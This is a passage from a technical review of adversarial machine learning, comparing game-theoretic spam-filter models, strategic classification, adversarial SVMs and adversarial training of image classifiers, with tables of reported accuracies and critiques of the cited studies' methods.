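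These results favour the separate objective, though perhaps not because the zero-sum filter is overly pessimistic, as Brückner and Scheffer argue. If it were, it should sometimes have lost to the ordinary filter. The zero-sum adversary may instead have been too weak where its strength mattered, on spam that the filter catches, as in the top row of the table.

A third version of the game suggests that much of the benefit came from a stricter cut-off. In this version, the follower's loss is the score itself, so the follower lowers the score of every message by the same amount, ‖w‖²/ρ, whether or not the message is spam. Training against this uniform shift mostly makes the cut-off stricter, yet this version still beat logistic regression by 48 comparisons to 6. It lost to the logistic version by 23 to 10. The gains on one collection also shrank as the number of training emails grew, so some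 of them may have come from a more conservative classifier when data are scarce.

Roussillon and Loiseau, in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, defend a nearly zero-sum model of fraud. They argue that a fraudster gains all or a fraction of what the bank loses. The bank also pays for false alarms, which the fraudster doesn't care about, but the fraudster's actions don't affect that cost. Adding it to the fraudster's payoff would therefore make the game zero-sum without changing the fraudster's behaviour.

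This answers part of Brückner and Scheffer's argument, which rests on a fraudster who doesn't care about the filter's false positives. It doesn't justify the zero-sum adversary in the table. Roussillon and Loiseau's attacker gains a fixed amount from a given attack if it goes undetected, and nothing extra for fooling the classifier by a wide margin.

### A penalty or a hard limit

A hard limit directly sets how far the simulated data may move, while under a penalty the learner can work out that distance only once the weights are known. In Brückner and Scheffer's word counts, raising ρ 256-fold reduced the changes to spam only about 19-fold, partly because the learner trains new weights at each ρ and larger weights make the adversary move farther. Benfield and colleagues wanted more direct control over the adversary. They also wanted to measure movement by cosine similarity, which Brückner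 and Scheffer's convex method could not accommodate.

The penalty also makes the adversary respond to the filter's confidence. Doubling all the weights of a filter without an intercept leaves every verdict the same but makes the filter more confident, and the penalised adversary may then move its messages up to twice as far. A spammer who cares only whether a message arrives would have no reason to do this. Under a hard limit on distance, doubling the weights would not change where the messages end up.

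Penalised games, however, can be much easier to solve. Wei and colleagues convert the squared-loss regression game into a least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere, and prove that their method can find the global optimum. On sparse artificial data with 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, their method took 0.7 seconds, compared with 342 seconds for the earlier exact method from *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*. With an exact solution, a learner who varies the penalty weight can attribute any change in the predictor to the adversary's strength. With the constrained model's algorithm, the predictor might instead have changed because the search stopped at a different point.

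### Costs in strategic classification

Research on strategic classification also gives the adversary a cost for altering data, but this adversary need not be a criminal. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses this in admissions, parents can buy books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues say the game is not zero-sum, because a good student and a good school both benefit from an admission, although Benfield and colleagues list the model among zero-sum games.

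An applicant in this model receives 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, minus the cost of any changes. Going from rejection to acceptance is therefore worth 2, so a rejected applicant makes the lowest-cost change that leads to acceptance, but only if it costs less than 2. The cost acts like a hard limit, except that applicants move no farther than necessary. If cost equals distance in the earlier example, the spammer moves the message at 1 just across the boundary and leaves the message at 3 and the one already delivered unchanged.

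Hardt and colleagues concentrate on separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)).

Here x is the original and y the altered version. In the school example, a family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books. For spam, the cost is the value a message loses when, for instance, the spammer removes the malware link. A simple case is the linear cost max(0, α·(y − x)), where α gives the cost per unit of each feature.

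With a linear cost, any change perpendicular to α is free. Hardt and colleagues show that the learner then loses nothing by using α as the classifier's weights and choosing only the cut-off from the data. The assumed costs therefore determine which features count, and any error in them carries over to the classifier. They also prove that when the cost can be any distance measure, even approximating the learner's best result is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

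They tested the linear version on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned costs to changes in 15 features, with high costs for removing links or phone numbers and for gaining followers, and a tenth of that for adding words or capital letters. The formula adds up the costs of all the changes before it sets negative totals to zero, so a negative cost on one feature can offset a positive cost on another. A spammer could remove links at no total cost by also losing enough followers, much as the cosine constraint lets an adversary stretch a message at no cost.

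In the tests, Hardt and colleagues let spammers respond to a true cost that differed from the assumed one, with the costs of individual changes varied at random and a squared-distance term added. Their classifier still did better than an ordinary one, even when spammers altered their posts only a little. But when they varied how much spammers could alter their posts, they scaled the true and assumed costs together. The learner therefore had the wrong costs for individual changes but roughly the right idea of the adversary's overall strength, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the learner overestimates or underestimates that strength.

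*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies the harder case in which the learner knows neither people's true features nor the cost of changing them.

### Limits on each feature

*Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) instead limits how far each feature may move. The learner is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that tries to leave the widest possible margin between two classes. The simulated adversary alters every malicious instance and no innocuous ones, choosing the permitted change that most increases the learner's loss.

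In their free-range attack, the change Δ to a feature with value x must satisfy

C_f(x_min − x) ≤ Δ ≤ C_f(x_max − x).

x_min and x_max are the ends of the feature's normal range, and C_f is the fraction of the distance to either end that the adversary may move the feature. Suppose a word's frequency ranges from 0 to 10 and is 2 in a spam message. With C_f = 0.3, the adversary may reduce it to as little as 1.4 or raise it to as much as 4.4. With C_f = 1, the adversary may choose any value in the range.

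A strong free-range adversary makes all spam look alike. For each feature, the change that hurts the learner most is towards the same end of the range for every message. At C_f = 0.9, the adversary moves each message nine tenths of the way to a single corner of the feature space, which may lie well beyond any legitimate mail. If it does, a linear boundary can't catch both the modified and the original spam without also blocking the legitimate mail in between.

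The restrained attack gives each malicious instance a target among the innocuous data. In the main experiments, the target is the average innocuous instance. If t is the target's value for a feature, the change must satisfy

0 ≤ (t − x)Δ ≤ C_ξ · (1 − C_δ·|t − x|/(|x| + |t|)) · (t − x)².

The left-hand inequality allows movement only towards the target. Dividing the right-hand one by (t − x)² gives the largest share of the gap that the adversary may close. C_ξ scales this share directly, so a higher value means more freedom. C_δ reduces the share when x and t are far apart relative to their size, so a higher value means less freedom. (It has nothing to do with the similarity threshold δ.)

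For example, if x is 6 and t is 2, the ratio |t − x|/(|x| + |t|) is one half. With C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.9, the adversary may close 55% of the gap and bring the feature down to 3.8. Lowering C_δ to 0.1 allows it to close 95% of the gap and reach 2.2.

The ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when x and t have opposite signs or when one of them is zero. In either case, the adversary can't move the feature at all if C_δ = 1. If the features are word counts, that rules out adding a word that the message doesn't already contain, one of the oldest tricks for getting past a filter. The limit also depends on where zero falls on the feature's scale. Subtracting 4 from both values in the example gives 2 and −2, which are just as far apart but have opposite signs, so C_δ = 1 would forbid a movement that it partly allowed before.

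### Assumed against actual attack strength

Zhou and colleagues varied both the attack assumed in training and the one in the test data. To simulate a test attack, they moved each malicious instance a fraction f of the way towards a randomly chosen innocuous one. At f = 1 the two are identical and no classifier can tell them apart, so the tables here stop at f = 0.7.

On artificial data with two well-separated classes of equal size, free-range training gave these accuracies:

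| Strength assumed in training | No attack | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary SVM) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.751 | 0.502 |
| C_f = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 0.512 |
| C_f = 0.3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.641 |
| C_f = 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.930 |
| C_f = 0.7 | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.891 |
| C_f = 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The best assumed strength rises with the actual one, from 0.3 at f = 0.5 to 0.5 at f = 0.7. Moderate overestimates do little harm here, since C_f = 0.5 lowers performance by only 0.004 when there is no attack. At C_f = 0.9 the classifier does no better than guessing, even against the strongest attack in the table. The restrained version was less sensitive to overestimates. At its most aggressive setting, C_δ = 0.1, accuracy stayed at about 0.88 throughout.

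The same experiment on spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, gave a more gradual pattern:

| Strength assumed in training | No attack | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary SVM) | 0.881 | 0.809 | 0.742 | 0.680 |
| C_f = 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.757 |
| C_f = 0.3 | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.833 | 0.772 |
| C_f = 0.5 | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.804 |
| C_f = 0.7 | 0.859 | 0.847 | 0.841 | 0.814 |
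| C_f = 0.9 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.815 | 0.802 |

Training at C_f = 0.9 lowered accuracy from 0.881 to 0.824 without an attack but raised it from 0.680 to 0.802 at f = 0.7. Restrained training did about equally well on these emails. With C_δ = 0.5, its accuracy was 0.874 without an attack and 0.804 at f = 0.7, compared with 0.870 and 0.804 for C_f = 0.5. Differences of one or two percentage points mean little, because the ordinary SVM's accuracy at f = 0.5 was 0.742 in one set of runs and 0.761 in the other.

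Restraining the adversary mattered much more on webspam, a collection of 350,000 web pages represented by counts of single bytes. Zhou and colleagues fixed C_δ at 1 for the restrained attack and varied C_ξ.

| Training | No attack | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.871 | 0.769 | 0.659 | 0.512 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 0.814 | 0.790 | 0.727 | 0.591 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.649 | 0.617 | 0.658 |
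| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.1 | 0.873 | 0.822 | 0.699 | 0.552 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.641 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.9 | 0.822 | 0.803 | 0.749 | 0.671 |

At f = 0.7, free-range training with C_f = 0.5 and restrained training with C_ξ = 0.9 perform almost equally well. Without an attack, the free-range classifier loses 19 percentage points and the restrained one loses 5. Zhou and colleagues write that restrained training loses nothing on this collection when there is no attack, which is true at C_ξ = 0.1 but not at the stronger settings. At C_f = 0.9 the result stays constant at 0.606, which suggests that the classifier gives every page the same label.

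On a second artificial data set, whose classes lie close together, restrained training barely improved accuracy under attack. At f = 0.5, accuracy was between 0.717 and 0.721 for every C_ξ from 0.1 to 0.9, compared with 0.714 for the ordinary SVM. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the data, but free-range training with C_f = 0.3 reached 0.807 on the same data. It also lowered accuracy without an attack from 0.932 to 0.859.

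The formula suggests a better explanation. C_δ was again 1, and the features can be positive or negative, so many malicious points probably had feature values with the opposite sign from their target's. The adversary couldn't move those features, because C_ξ was multiplied by zero. On webspam the features are never negative, which would explain why C_ξ had a clear effect there. The result looks like a failure of the limit rather than evidence that restraint doesn't help when classes are hard to separate.

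The test attack also somewhat favours restrained training. Zhou and colleagues chose it to differ from both training attacks, but it moves malicious instances towards innocuous ones, as the restrained adversary does. It also ignores the classifier's weights. A spammer who could probe the filter might move instances in a direction closer to the free-range adversary's.

Each column of these grids shows how performance changes with the assumed strength when the test data are fixed, as in Benfield and colleagues' tests on each year's mail. The no-attack column for spambase shows only that C_f = 0.7 and C_f = 0.9 both do worse than no adversarial training. The other columns show that 0.7 is the best choice against strong attacks, while 0.9 does worse than 0.7 at every strength. Compared with the ordinary SVM, 0.7 does 2.2 percentage points worse if no attack comes and 13.4 points better at f =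 0.7. If those were the only two possibilities, 0.7 would do better on average whenever the chance of the attack exceeded about 14%. A poor result on a single year's mail could mean that the setting prepares for a stronger adversary than that year contained, or that it is too extreme to be useful in any year.

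## The share of perturbed examples in neural network training

Zhou and colleagues altered every malicious instance and varied only how far each one moved. Neural network researchers have also varied how many examples the learner alters, mostly using photographs and mostly to save computing time.

A neural network learns from small batches of examples and adjusts its weights slightly after each batch. In adversarial training, the learner first perturbs some of the images in the batch, moving each within the radius ε in a direction that raises the current network's loss. This adversary responds only to the current network, unlike the one in the constrained game. A one-step attack moves the image once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and moves the image back within the radius whenever it leaves. Each step needs another pass through the network, so perturbing every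 image takes a lot of computation.

### The number of perturbed images in a batch

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used a loss that separates the number of perturbed images from their weight. For a batch of b images, k of them perturbed, it is

Loss = [Σ L(unperturbed) + λ Σ L(perturbed)] / (b − k + λk).

If k of the b images in a batch are perturbed, and each has weight λ relative to an unperturbed image, the perturbed images have λk/(b − k + λk) of the total weight. Setting λ = 1 gives the plain sum from the constrained game, and λ = (b − k)/k gives its averaged version. In most of their experiments, Kurakin and colleagues perturbed 16 images in each batch of 32 and set λ = 0.3, so the perturbed half of each batch had 23% of the weight.

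They also varied k with the Inception v3 network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the percentage of test images the network classified correctly, with ε measured on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale. The second column assumes λ stayed at 0.3.

| Perturbed images in a batch of 32 | Their share of the weight | Unperturbed test images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
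|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2 | 31.5 | 27.7 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 69.4 | 65.8 |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1 | 73.0 | 75.3 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 75.8 |

Four perturbed images per batch brought most of the benefit and did not lower accuracy on unperturbed images. Using more than 16 changed accuracy under attack by less than one percentage point in either direction and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by up to 1.3 points, which Kurakin and colleagues round to 1. Because λ was fixed, the number of perturbed images and their total weight change together in every row, so the early gains could have come from either. Between 16 and 24 images the weight doubles with almost no effect, so neither seems to matter much in that range.

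The direction of the perturbation matters, so including altered images in training is not enough by itself. In a separate comparison, Kurakin and colleagues trained on images with random changes, and accuracy at ε = 16 was 32.7%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training and 72.2% for training on their usual one-step attack.

The high accuracies in the table apply only to one-step attacks. Under a multi-step attack at ε = 16, the adversarially trained network classified 1.5% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Training and testing on the same attack can make perturbed images easier to classify than unperturbed ones. With a one-step attack that used the correct label to compute its changes, accuracy was 87.0% on perturbed images and 76.6% on the originals. Kurakin and colleagues think the network had learned to predict the label from the perturbation.

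Later studies usually test with a stronger attack than they train on, but within the same radius. The test adversary is therefore about as powerful as the one simulated in training, and over-pessimism can show up only as lower accuracy on unperturbed images. None of these studies tests on later data, where real adversaries might have moved less far or in another direction.

### Perturbing a fixed part of the training set

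Kurakin and colleagues perturb different images in each batch, so over a long training run they perturb nearly every image. But in the constrained game, the adversary controls the same m instances throughout. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) come closer to this in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, where they divide the training set in two before training and only ever perturb the images in one part.

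Their main tests use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained with seven-step PGD and tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. A network trained only on unperturbed images classified almost no attacked images correctly. When they perturbed only the cats during training, robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) on the other nine classes was 37.8%, compared with 17.1% when they perturbed only the cars.

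Classes that were harder for an ordinary network generally transferred more robustness to the others. Similarity between classes did not explain the differences, since perturbing cats gave 53% robust accuracy on trucks, while perturbing cars gave only 35%. When only cats were perturbed, robust accuracy on the other classes was 58.0% at half the radius and 12.0% at twice the radius.

When the learner perturbed only one class, robust accuracy on that class was higher in all ten runs than when it perturbed everything. It was 94% instead of 85% for cars, and 50% instead of 41% for cats. This is relevant to spam filters, where the learner typically perturbs only spam. The network probably learned to predict the perturbed class in doubtful cases, much as a filter trained on disguised spam becomes more likely to label a message as spam.

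Losch and colleagues also chose individual images from all classes. Starting with the images about which an ordinary network was least certain, they obtained these results on CIFAR-10:

| Share of training images perturbed | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.9 | 52.1 |
| 20% | 91.2 | 59.1 |
| 30% | 90.5 | 63.3 |
| 50% | 89.4 | 66.3 |
| 70% | 89.2 | 67.7 |
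| 100% | 89.2 | 69.0 |

Perturbing half of the training images gave 96% of the robust accuracy reached by perturbing all of them. Random subsets did about as well as subsets of the hardest images, both on this dataset and on two with more classes, while subsets of the easiest images did much worse. Losch and colleagues suggest that variety among the perturbed images matters more than their closeness to the boundary between classes.

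The experiments in the table limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered image. When Losch and colleagues instead limited the change to each pixel, perturbing only the hardest 10% of images reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero. Perturbing random or easy subsets of the same size did not cause this collapse.

### Changing the weight alone

In these subset experiments every image had the same weight, so a larger subset also had more total weight. Losch and colleagues separated subset size from total weight in a test of whether robustness carries over to a new task. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, then kept its features fixed and trained a small new classifier on them for CIFAR-10.

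With images from 10 of the 100 classes perturbed and all images weighted equally, robust accuracy on the new task was 8%. Giving each perturbed image nine times the weight of an unperturbed one, so that the two groups counted equally, raised robust accuracy to 30%. The same images were perturbed in both cases, so the gain came from the weighting.

Weighting the perturbed and unperturbed groups equally works poorly when the perturbed group is large. If the learner perturbs 90 of the 100 classes, equal weighting cuts their share of the total weight from 90% to 50%. Losch and colleagues therefore gave the perturbed group more than half the weight at every group size, from two thirds with 10 classes to about 91% with 90. With such weights, perturbing 30% of the images came close to the result of perturbing them all. On the original task, however, the never-perturbed classes lost both ordinary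 and robust accuracy.

They also tried TRADES, a method that adds a penalty for vulnerability to the ordinary loss and multiplies it by a weight β. Perturbing only cats in CIFAR-10, they varied β:

| Weight β | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Robust accuracy on the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4 | 32.0 |
| 6 | 85.9 | 42.1 |
| 12 | 81.0 | 42.9 |
| 24 | 81.6 | 41.8 |

Robustness barely improves beyond β = 6, but doubling β lowers accuracy on unperturbed images by another 5 points. This loss can occur even if no more images are perturbed.

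### Selecting images during training

Several methods choose which images to perturb as training goes on. In an early example, *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, Gupta and Narayan (2023) looked for images whose predicted class changed when they added random noise or a few grid lines. They perturbed only these images, about 30% to 40% of the training set, and only in every third batch. On CIFAR-10, this cut training time from 49.7 to 25.1 hours and lowered robust accuracy from 86.1% to 85.5%. They used a one-step attack for both training and testing. They did not try random subsets, so the shorter training time does not show that their selection rule helped.

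*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) made that comparison, perturbing a quarter of each batch. Its first selection rule favours images with a small margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other. If the correct class scores 5 and the runner-up 4.5, the margin is 0.5, and the image is ten times as likely to be drawn as one with a margin of 5. The second rule favours images that would push the network's weights in the same direction as the whole batch would.

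Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, argue that a margin describes the network only at the image itself, so a confidently classified image may still sit next to a sudden change in the network's output. They flip, shift or partly erase each image x to make a variant x′ that should keep the same label, and compute

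score = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / (‖x − x′‖ + η),

where f gives the network's scores for all classes and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They perturb the images with the highest scores in each batch. A flipped image usually lies far outside the radius of the attack, however, so a high score need not mean that the network is unstable within that radius.

Both studies tested on CIFAR-10, with PGD attacks of 40 steps for Ye and colleagues and 50 for Asante and colleagues.

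| Study | Images perturbed in each batch | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | random 25% | 71.3 | 30.2 |
| | 25% by gradient direction | 73.5 | 32.2 |
| | 25% by small margin | 79.3 | 40.3 |
| | all | 78.7 | 38.0 |
| Asante and colleagues | random 20% | 71.4 | 32.0 |
| | 20% by small margin | 73.6 | 31.9 |
| | 20% by local stability | 74.4 | 38.5 |
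| | all | 73.9 | 36.1 |

Ye and colleagues found that selecting examples by margin gave a gain of 10 percentage points over random selection, but Asante and colleagues found no consistent gain. In their tests, the margin rule beat random selection on CIFAR-100 but did worse on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

Selecting examples by local stability beat selecting them at random on all four datasets. With 20% of each batch perturbed, robust accuracy rose from 10.2% to 18.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 8.8% to 12.9% on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy on unperturbed images also rose, from 42.3% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 29.0% to 38.7% on Tiny-ImageNet. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, robust accuracy rose from 91.8% to 93.5%.

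These gains may be partly due to weak comparison runs. In both studies, networks trained with random subsets did worse on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images than those trained with every image perturbed. Yet Kurakin et al. and Losch et al. found that perturbing fewer images led to better accuracy on unperturbed ones. The random-subset networks may have been trained badly, which would make any selection rule look good by comparison.

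There are other reasons for caution. In Ye and colleagues' test, a network with no adversarial training kept 11.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Asante and colleagues' test, such a network kept none, as expected from a strong attack of this size. Ye and colleagues also announce a test with AutoAttack but report no results from it.

The savings in time are also less clear than the savings in perturbed images. Ye and colleagues report nearly halving the training time, but by their own figures it fell from 255.6 minutes to 198.5, a reduction of 22%. Asante and colleagues cut the time by 56% on CIFAR-100 but by only 14% on CIFAR-10. The two datasets have the same number of training images, so the savings should have been similar. Their method took about 16 minutes on both, but perturbing every image took 19 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 37 on CIFAR-100, a difference they do not explain.

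### Hard examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that some difficult images do harm, although margin-based selection assumes that such images are the most useful to perturb. They rank images by how often the network misclassifies them during training, then remove the hardest or reduce their influence. The removed images are left out of training entirely, whereas the subset experiments keep the unselected images in unperturbed form.

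Their results on CIFAR-10, with a strong automated attack as the test, include these:

| Treatment of the 50,000 training images | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb all | 87.2 | 51.8 |
| Remove the 10,000 easiest | 87.3 | 49.7 |
| Remove the 10,000 hardest | 84.7 | 53.4 |
| Give harder images less weight | 86.1 | 53.2 |
| Soften all labels equally | 87.0 | 52.0 |
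| Soften the labels of harder images more | 87.1 | 54.0 |

Softening a label means training the network to be less than fully confident in the correct class. In the last row, the target confidence falls from 100% for the easiest image to 50% for the hardest. The average amount of softening is almost the same in the last two rows, so the 2-point difference between them shows the effect of softening the labels of harder images more. Lee and colleagues did not test removing a random 10,000 images from the full set, so it is unclear how much of the change in the third row came from having less data.

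Lee and colleagues argue that the network can only memorise the hardest images, and one of their tests supports this. A network trained adversarially on only the 10,000 hardest images had a robust accuracy of 8.7%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Training on the 10,000 easiest gave 39.6%. They also prove that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy in a simplified model, but the model assumes that such examples contain no feature that survives an attack.

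This seems to contradict Losch and colleagues' finding that hard images were at least as useful as random ones. The size and type of perturbation may explain the difference. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, removing hard images helped less as the radius shrank. Losch and colleagues' hardest images failed only when the attack limited the change to each pixel, as Lee and colleagues' attacks did. A hard image may be informative under a mild attack but impossible to learn from under a stronger one.

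### Number, weight and choice

The weight of the perturbed examples seems to matter most when there are few of them. In Losch and colleagues' transfer test, changing only the weight nearly quadrupled robust accuracy. Perturbing more examples helps up to about half of the training set and adds little after that, although the weight usually rose with the number. The choice of examples matters mainly because some choices are bad, such as taking only the easiest images or, under some attacks, only the hardest. Random selection avoids both, and there is still only weak evidence that a cleverer rule does much better.

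These findings are hard to apply to the budgets of 1 to 10 messages in 2,000 that Benfield and colleagues tested. The smallest perturbed share in the image experiments was about 5%, when Losch and colleagues added 2,500 images of rodents to CIFAR-10 and perturbed only those. This gave 33.3% robust accuracy on the original ten classes. Ten messages in 2,000 are 0.5%, and under averaged losses each would have 199 times the weight of a static one. The largest such ratio in Losch and colleagues' transfer tests with whole classes was 18. With so much weight on so few messages, which ones the adversary receives could matter far more than the choice of images did in the image experiments.

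## The size of perturbations in neural network training

When the learner perturbs every training image, the adversary's power depends only on the perturbation radius ε. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, give the usual objective as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + Δ, y; θ).

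Here θ is the network's weights, Δ is the change to image x, and L is the loss on the correct label y. For each image, the adversary picks the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the learner picks the weights that minimise the average loss under those changes. This is a zero-sum game of the kind Brückner and Scheffer criticised.

The radius limits how far the adversary may change an image, as the similarity threshold does for text, except that a larger radius allows more change and a higher threshold allows less. The adversary always has a best response under the radius limit, which is not guaranteed under the cosine limit.

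How far a given radius lets an image move depends on how distance is measured. Most studies limit the change to each pixel value, and ε = 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Others limit the straight-line distance between the original and modified images. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by just 1/255 moves the image a straight-line distance of 0.22.

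### Fragile features

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that accuracy on unaltered data and accuracy under attack can conflict even in a simple setting. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a version with concrete numbers. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean 10y/√d and standard deviation 1.

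With d = 10,000, each weak feature has a mean of only 0.1 in the direction of the label, so one feature alone barely helps predict the label. The average of all 10,000 almost always predicts it correctly, because averaging reduces the noise to 0.01. But an adversary who may move every feature by ε can shift that average by the full ε.

| Radius ε | Accuracy using the average of the weak features | Accuracy using the strong feature |
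|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically 100% | 90% |
| 0.05 | practically 100% | 90% |
| 0.09 | 84% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.20 | practically 0% | 90% |

If the learner has to choose between these two classifiers, training with a radius below about 0.087 does not reduce accuracy on unaltered data. Above that radius, the strong feature is the better choice, and accuracy on unaltered data drops by 10 points at once. Real images presumably contain features of many strengths, in which case accuracy would fall gradually as the radius grows.

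Combining both kinds of feature does not remove the conflict at ε = 0.2, because the adversary can make the weak features look exactly as they would under the opposite label. An attacked input whose strong feature is right then looks the same as an unaltered input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such unaltered inputs are 10% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy must classify at least nine tenths of them correctly. It therefore misclassifies at least nine tenths of the attacked inputs that look like them, and its accuracy under attack cannot exceed 9%.

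Real images contain similar weak features. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, altered medical images by at most 4/255 so that a trained network mistook each for a randomly chosen class. They then trained a new network on the altered images, each labelled with that wrong class. To a person these images would look unchanged but mislabelled, so only the fragile patterns still matched the labels. The new network reached 59% accuracy on unaltered tissue images with their true labels, compared with 11% for guessing.

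Zhang and colleagues, who introduced TRADES in 2019, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an adversary could push across the boundary within the radius. At ε = 0.2 in the example, the average of the weak features has almost no ordinary error and a boundary error of almost 100%. The strong feature has 10% and 0%. The TRADES loss follows the same split:

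L(x, y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x + Δ)),

where KL measures how much the network's predicted probabilities differ between the original and the perturbed image. The radius decides how wide a zone around the boundary counts, while β sets the price of having data in it. Two networks trained at the same ε can therefore give up very different amounts of ordinary accuracy, as in the test by Losch and colleagues that varied β.

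### Whether the cost is inevitable

The two-feature example depends on overlapping classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if classes are r-separated, meaning that inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, then some classifier is perfectly accurate even when an adversary moves every input by less than r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearer class. The moved input is still nearer to its own class, so its label does not change.

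This shows that a good classifier exists, but a learner with a limited training set may still fail to find it. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered standard accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network scored 100% on both measures on its training images, so it was flexible enough to be both accurate and robust, but this did not carry over to new images. The paper also constructs a problem with a convex training loss in which the best possible predictor is both accurate and robust, yet adversarial training still lowers standard accuracy because there are too few examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also emphasizes that robust classifiers are limited by the amount of training data.

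As critics argue, accuracy and robustness need not conflict, at least when the perturbation radius is smaller than half the gap between classes. But a robust model trained on a fixed training set still loses accuracy, whatever the cause.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that high accuracy on test data from a single environment often depends on shortcuts that hold only in that environment, so training that discourages shortcuts lowers that accuracy. If so, some of the accuracy lost with a larger perturbation radius would not have carried over to other environments anyway.

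### Few examples and attacks on the signal

Adversarial training can make a classifier worse at resisting the attack it was trained on. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for linear classifiers when the training set has fewer examples than features and the attack targets the information that identifies the class.

In their model, one feature is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the other features are noise. The adversary can change only the informative feature, and not by enough to flip its sign. A classifier that used this feature alone would make no mistakes, with or without the attack. But with so few examples, the noise features can also separate the training set by chance. Adversarial training shrinks the informative feature in the training data, so the classifier relies more on the noise.

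In one example, there are 1,000 features and 50 examples, r is 12, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the test attack moves the informative feature by up to 4.5. Clarysse and colleagues' formula contains one random quantity, which they bound. At the midpoint of the bounds, the error under attack is about 2% with ordinary training. It rises to 16% with a training radius of 3 and to 31% with a radius of 4.5, which matches the attack.

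The same effect appeared in photographs of birds pasted onto random backgrounds, where the adversary could brighten or darken the bird. Adversarial training raised the error under this attack with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. With 20 images, a larger training radius made the network slightly less likely to change its prediction under attack, but increased its error on unattacked images by more.

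The result could matter for spam filters, because a spammer who disguises the words that give a message away is also attacking the informative features. But the proof does not cover Benfield and colleagues' experiments, because they trained on 2,000 messages, each represented by 512 numbers. A filter that trained on a few hundred messages and counted thousands of different words would be closer to the conditions the proof covers.

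### Larger radii against larger attacks

*SORA* (2026) varies the training radius on CIFAR-10 for several fast adversarial training methods, which save time by using very few attack steps. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then under a ten-step PGD attack.

| Training radius | N-FGSM | SORA | MultiGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.4 / 66.4 | 87.9 / 66.9 | 87.6 / 66.5 |
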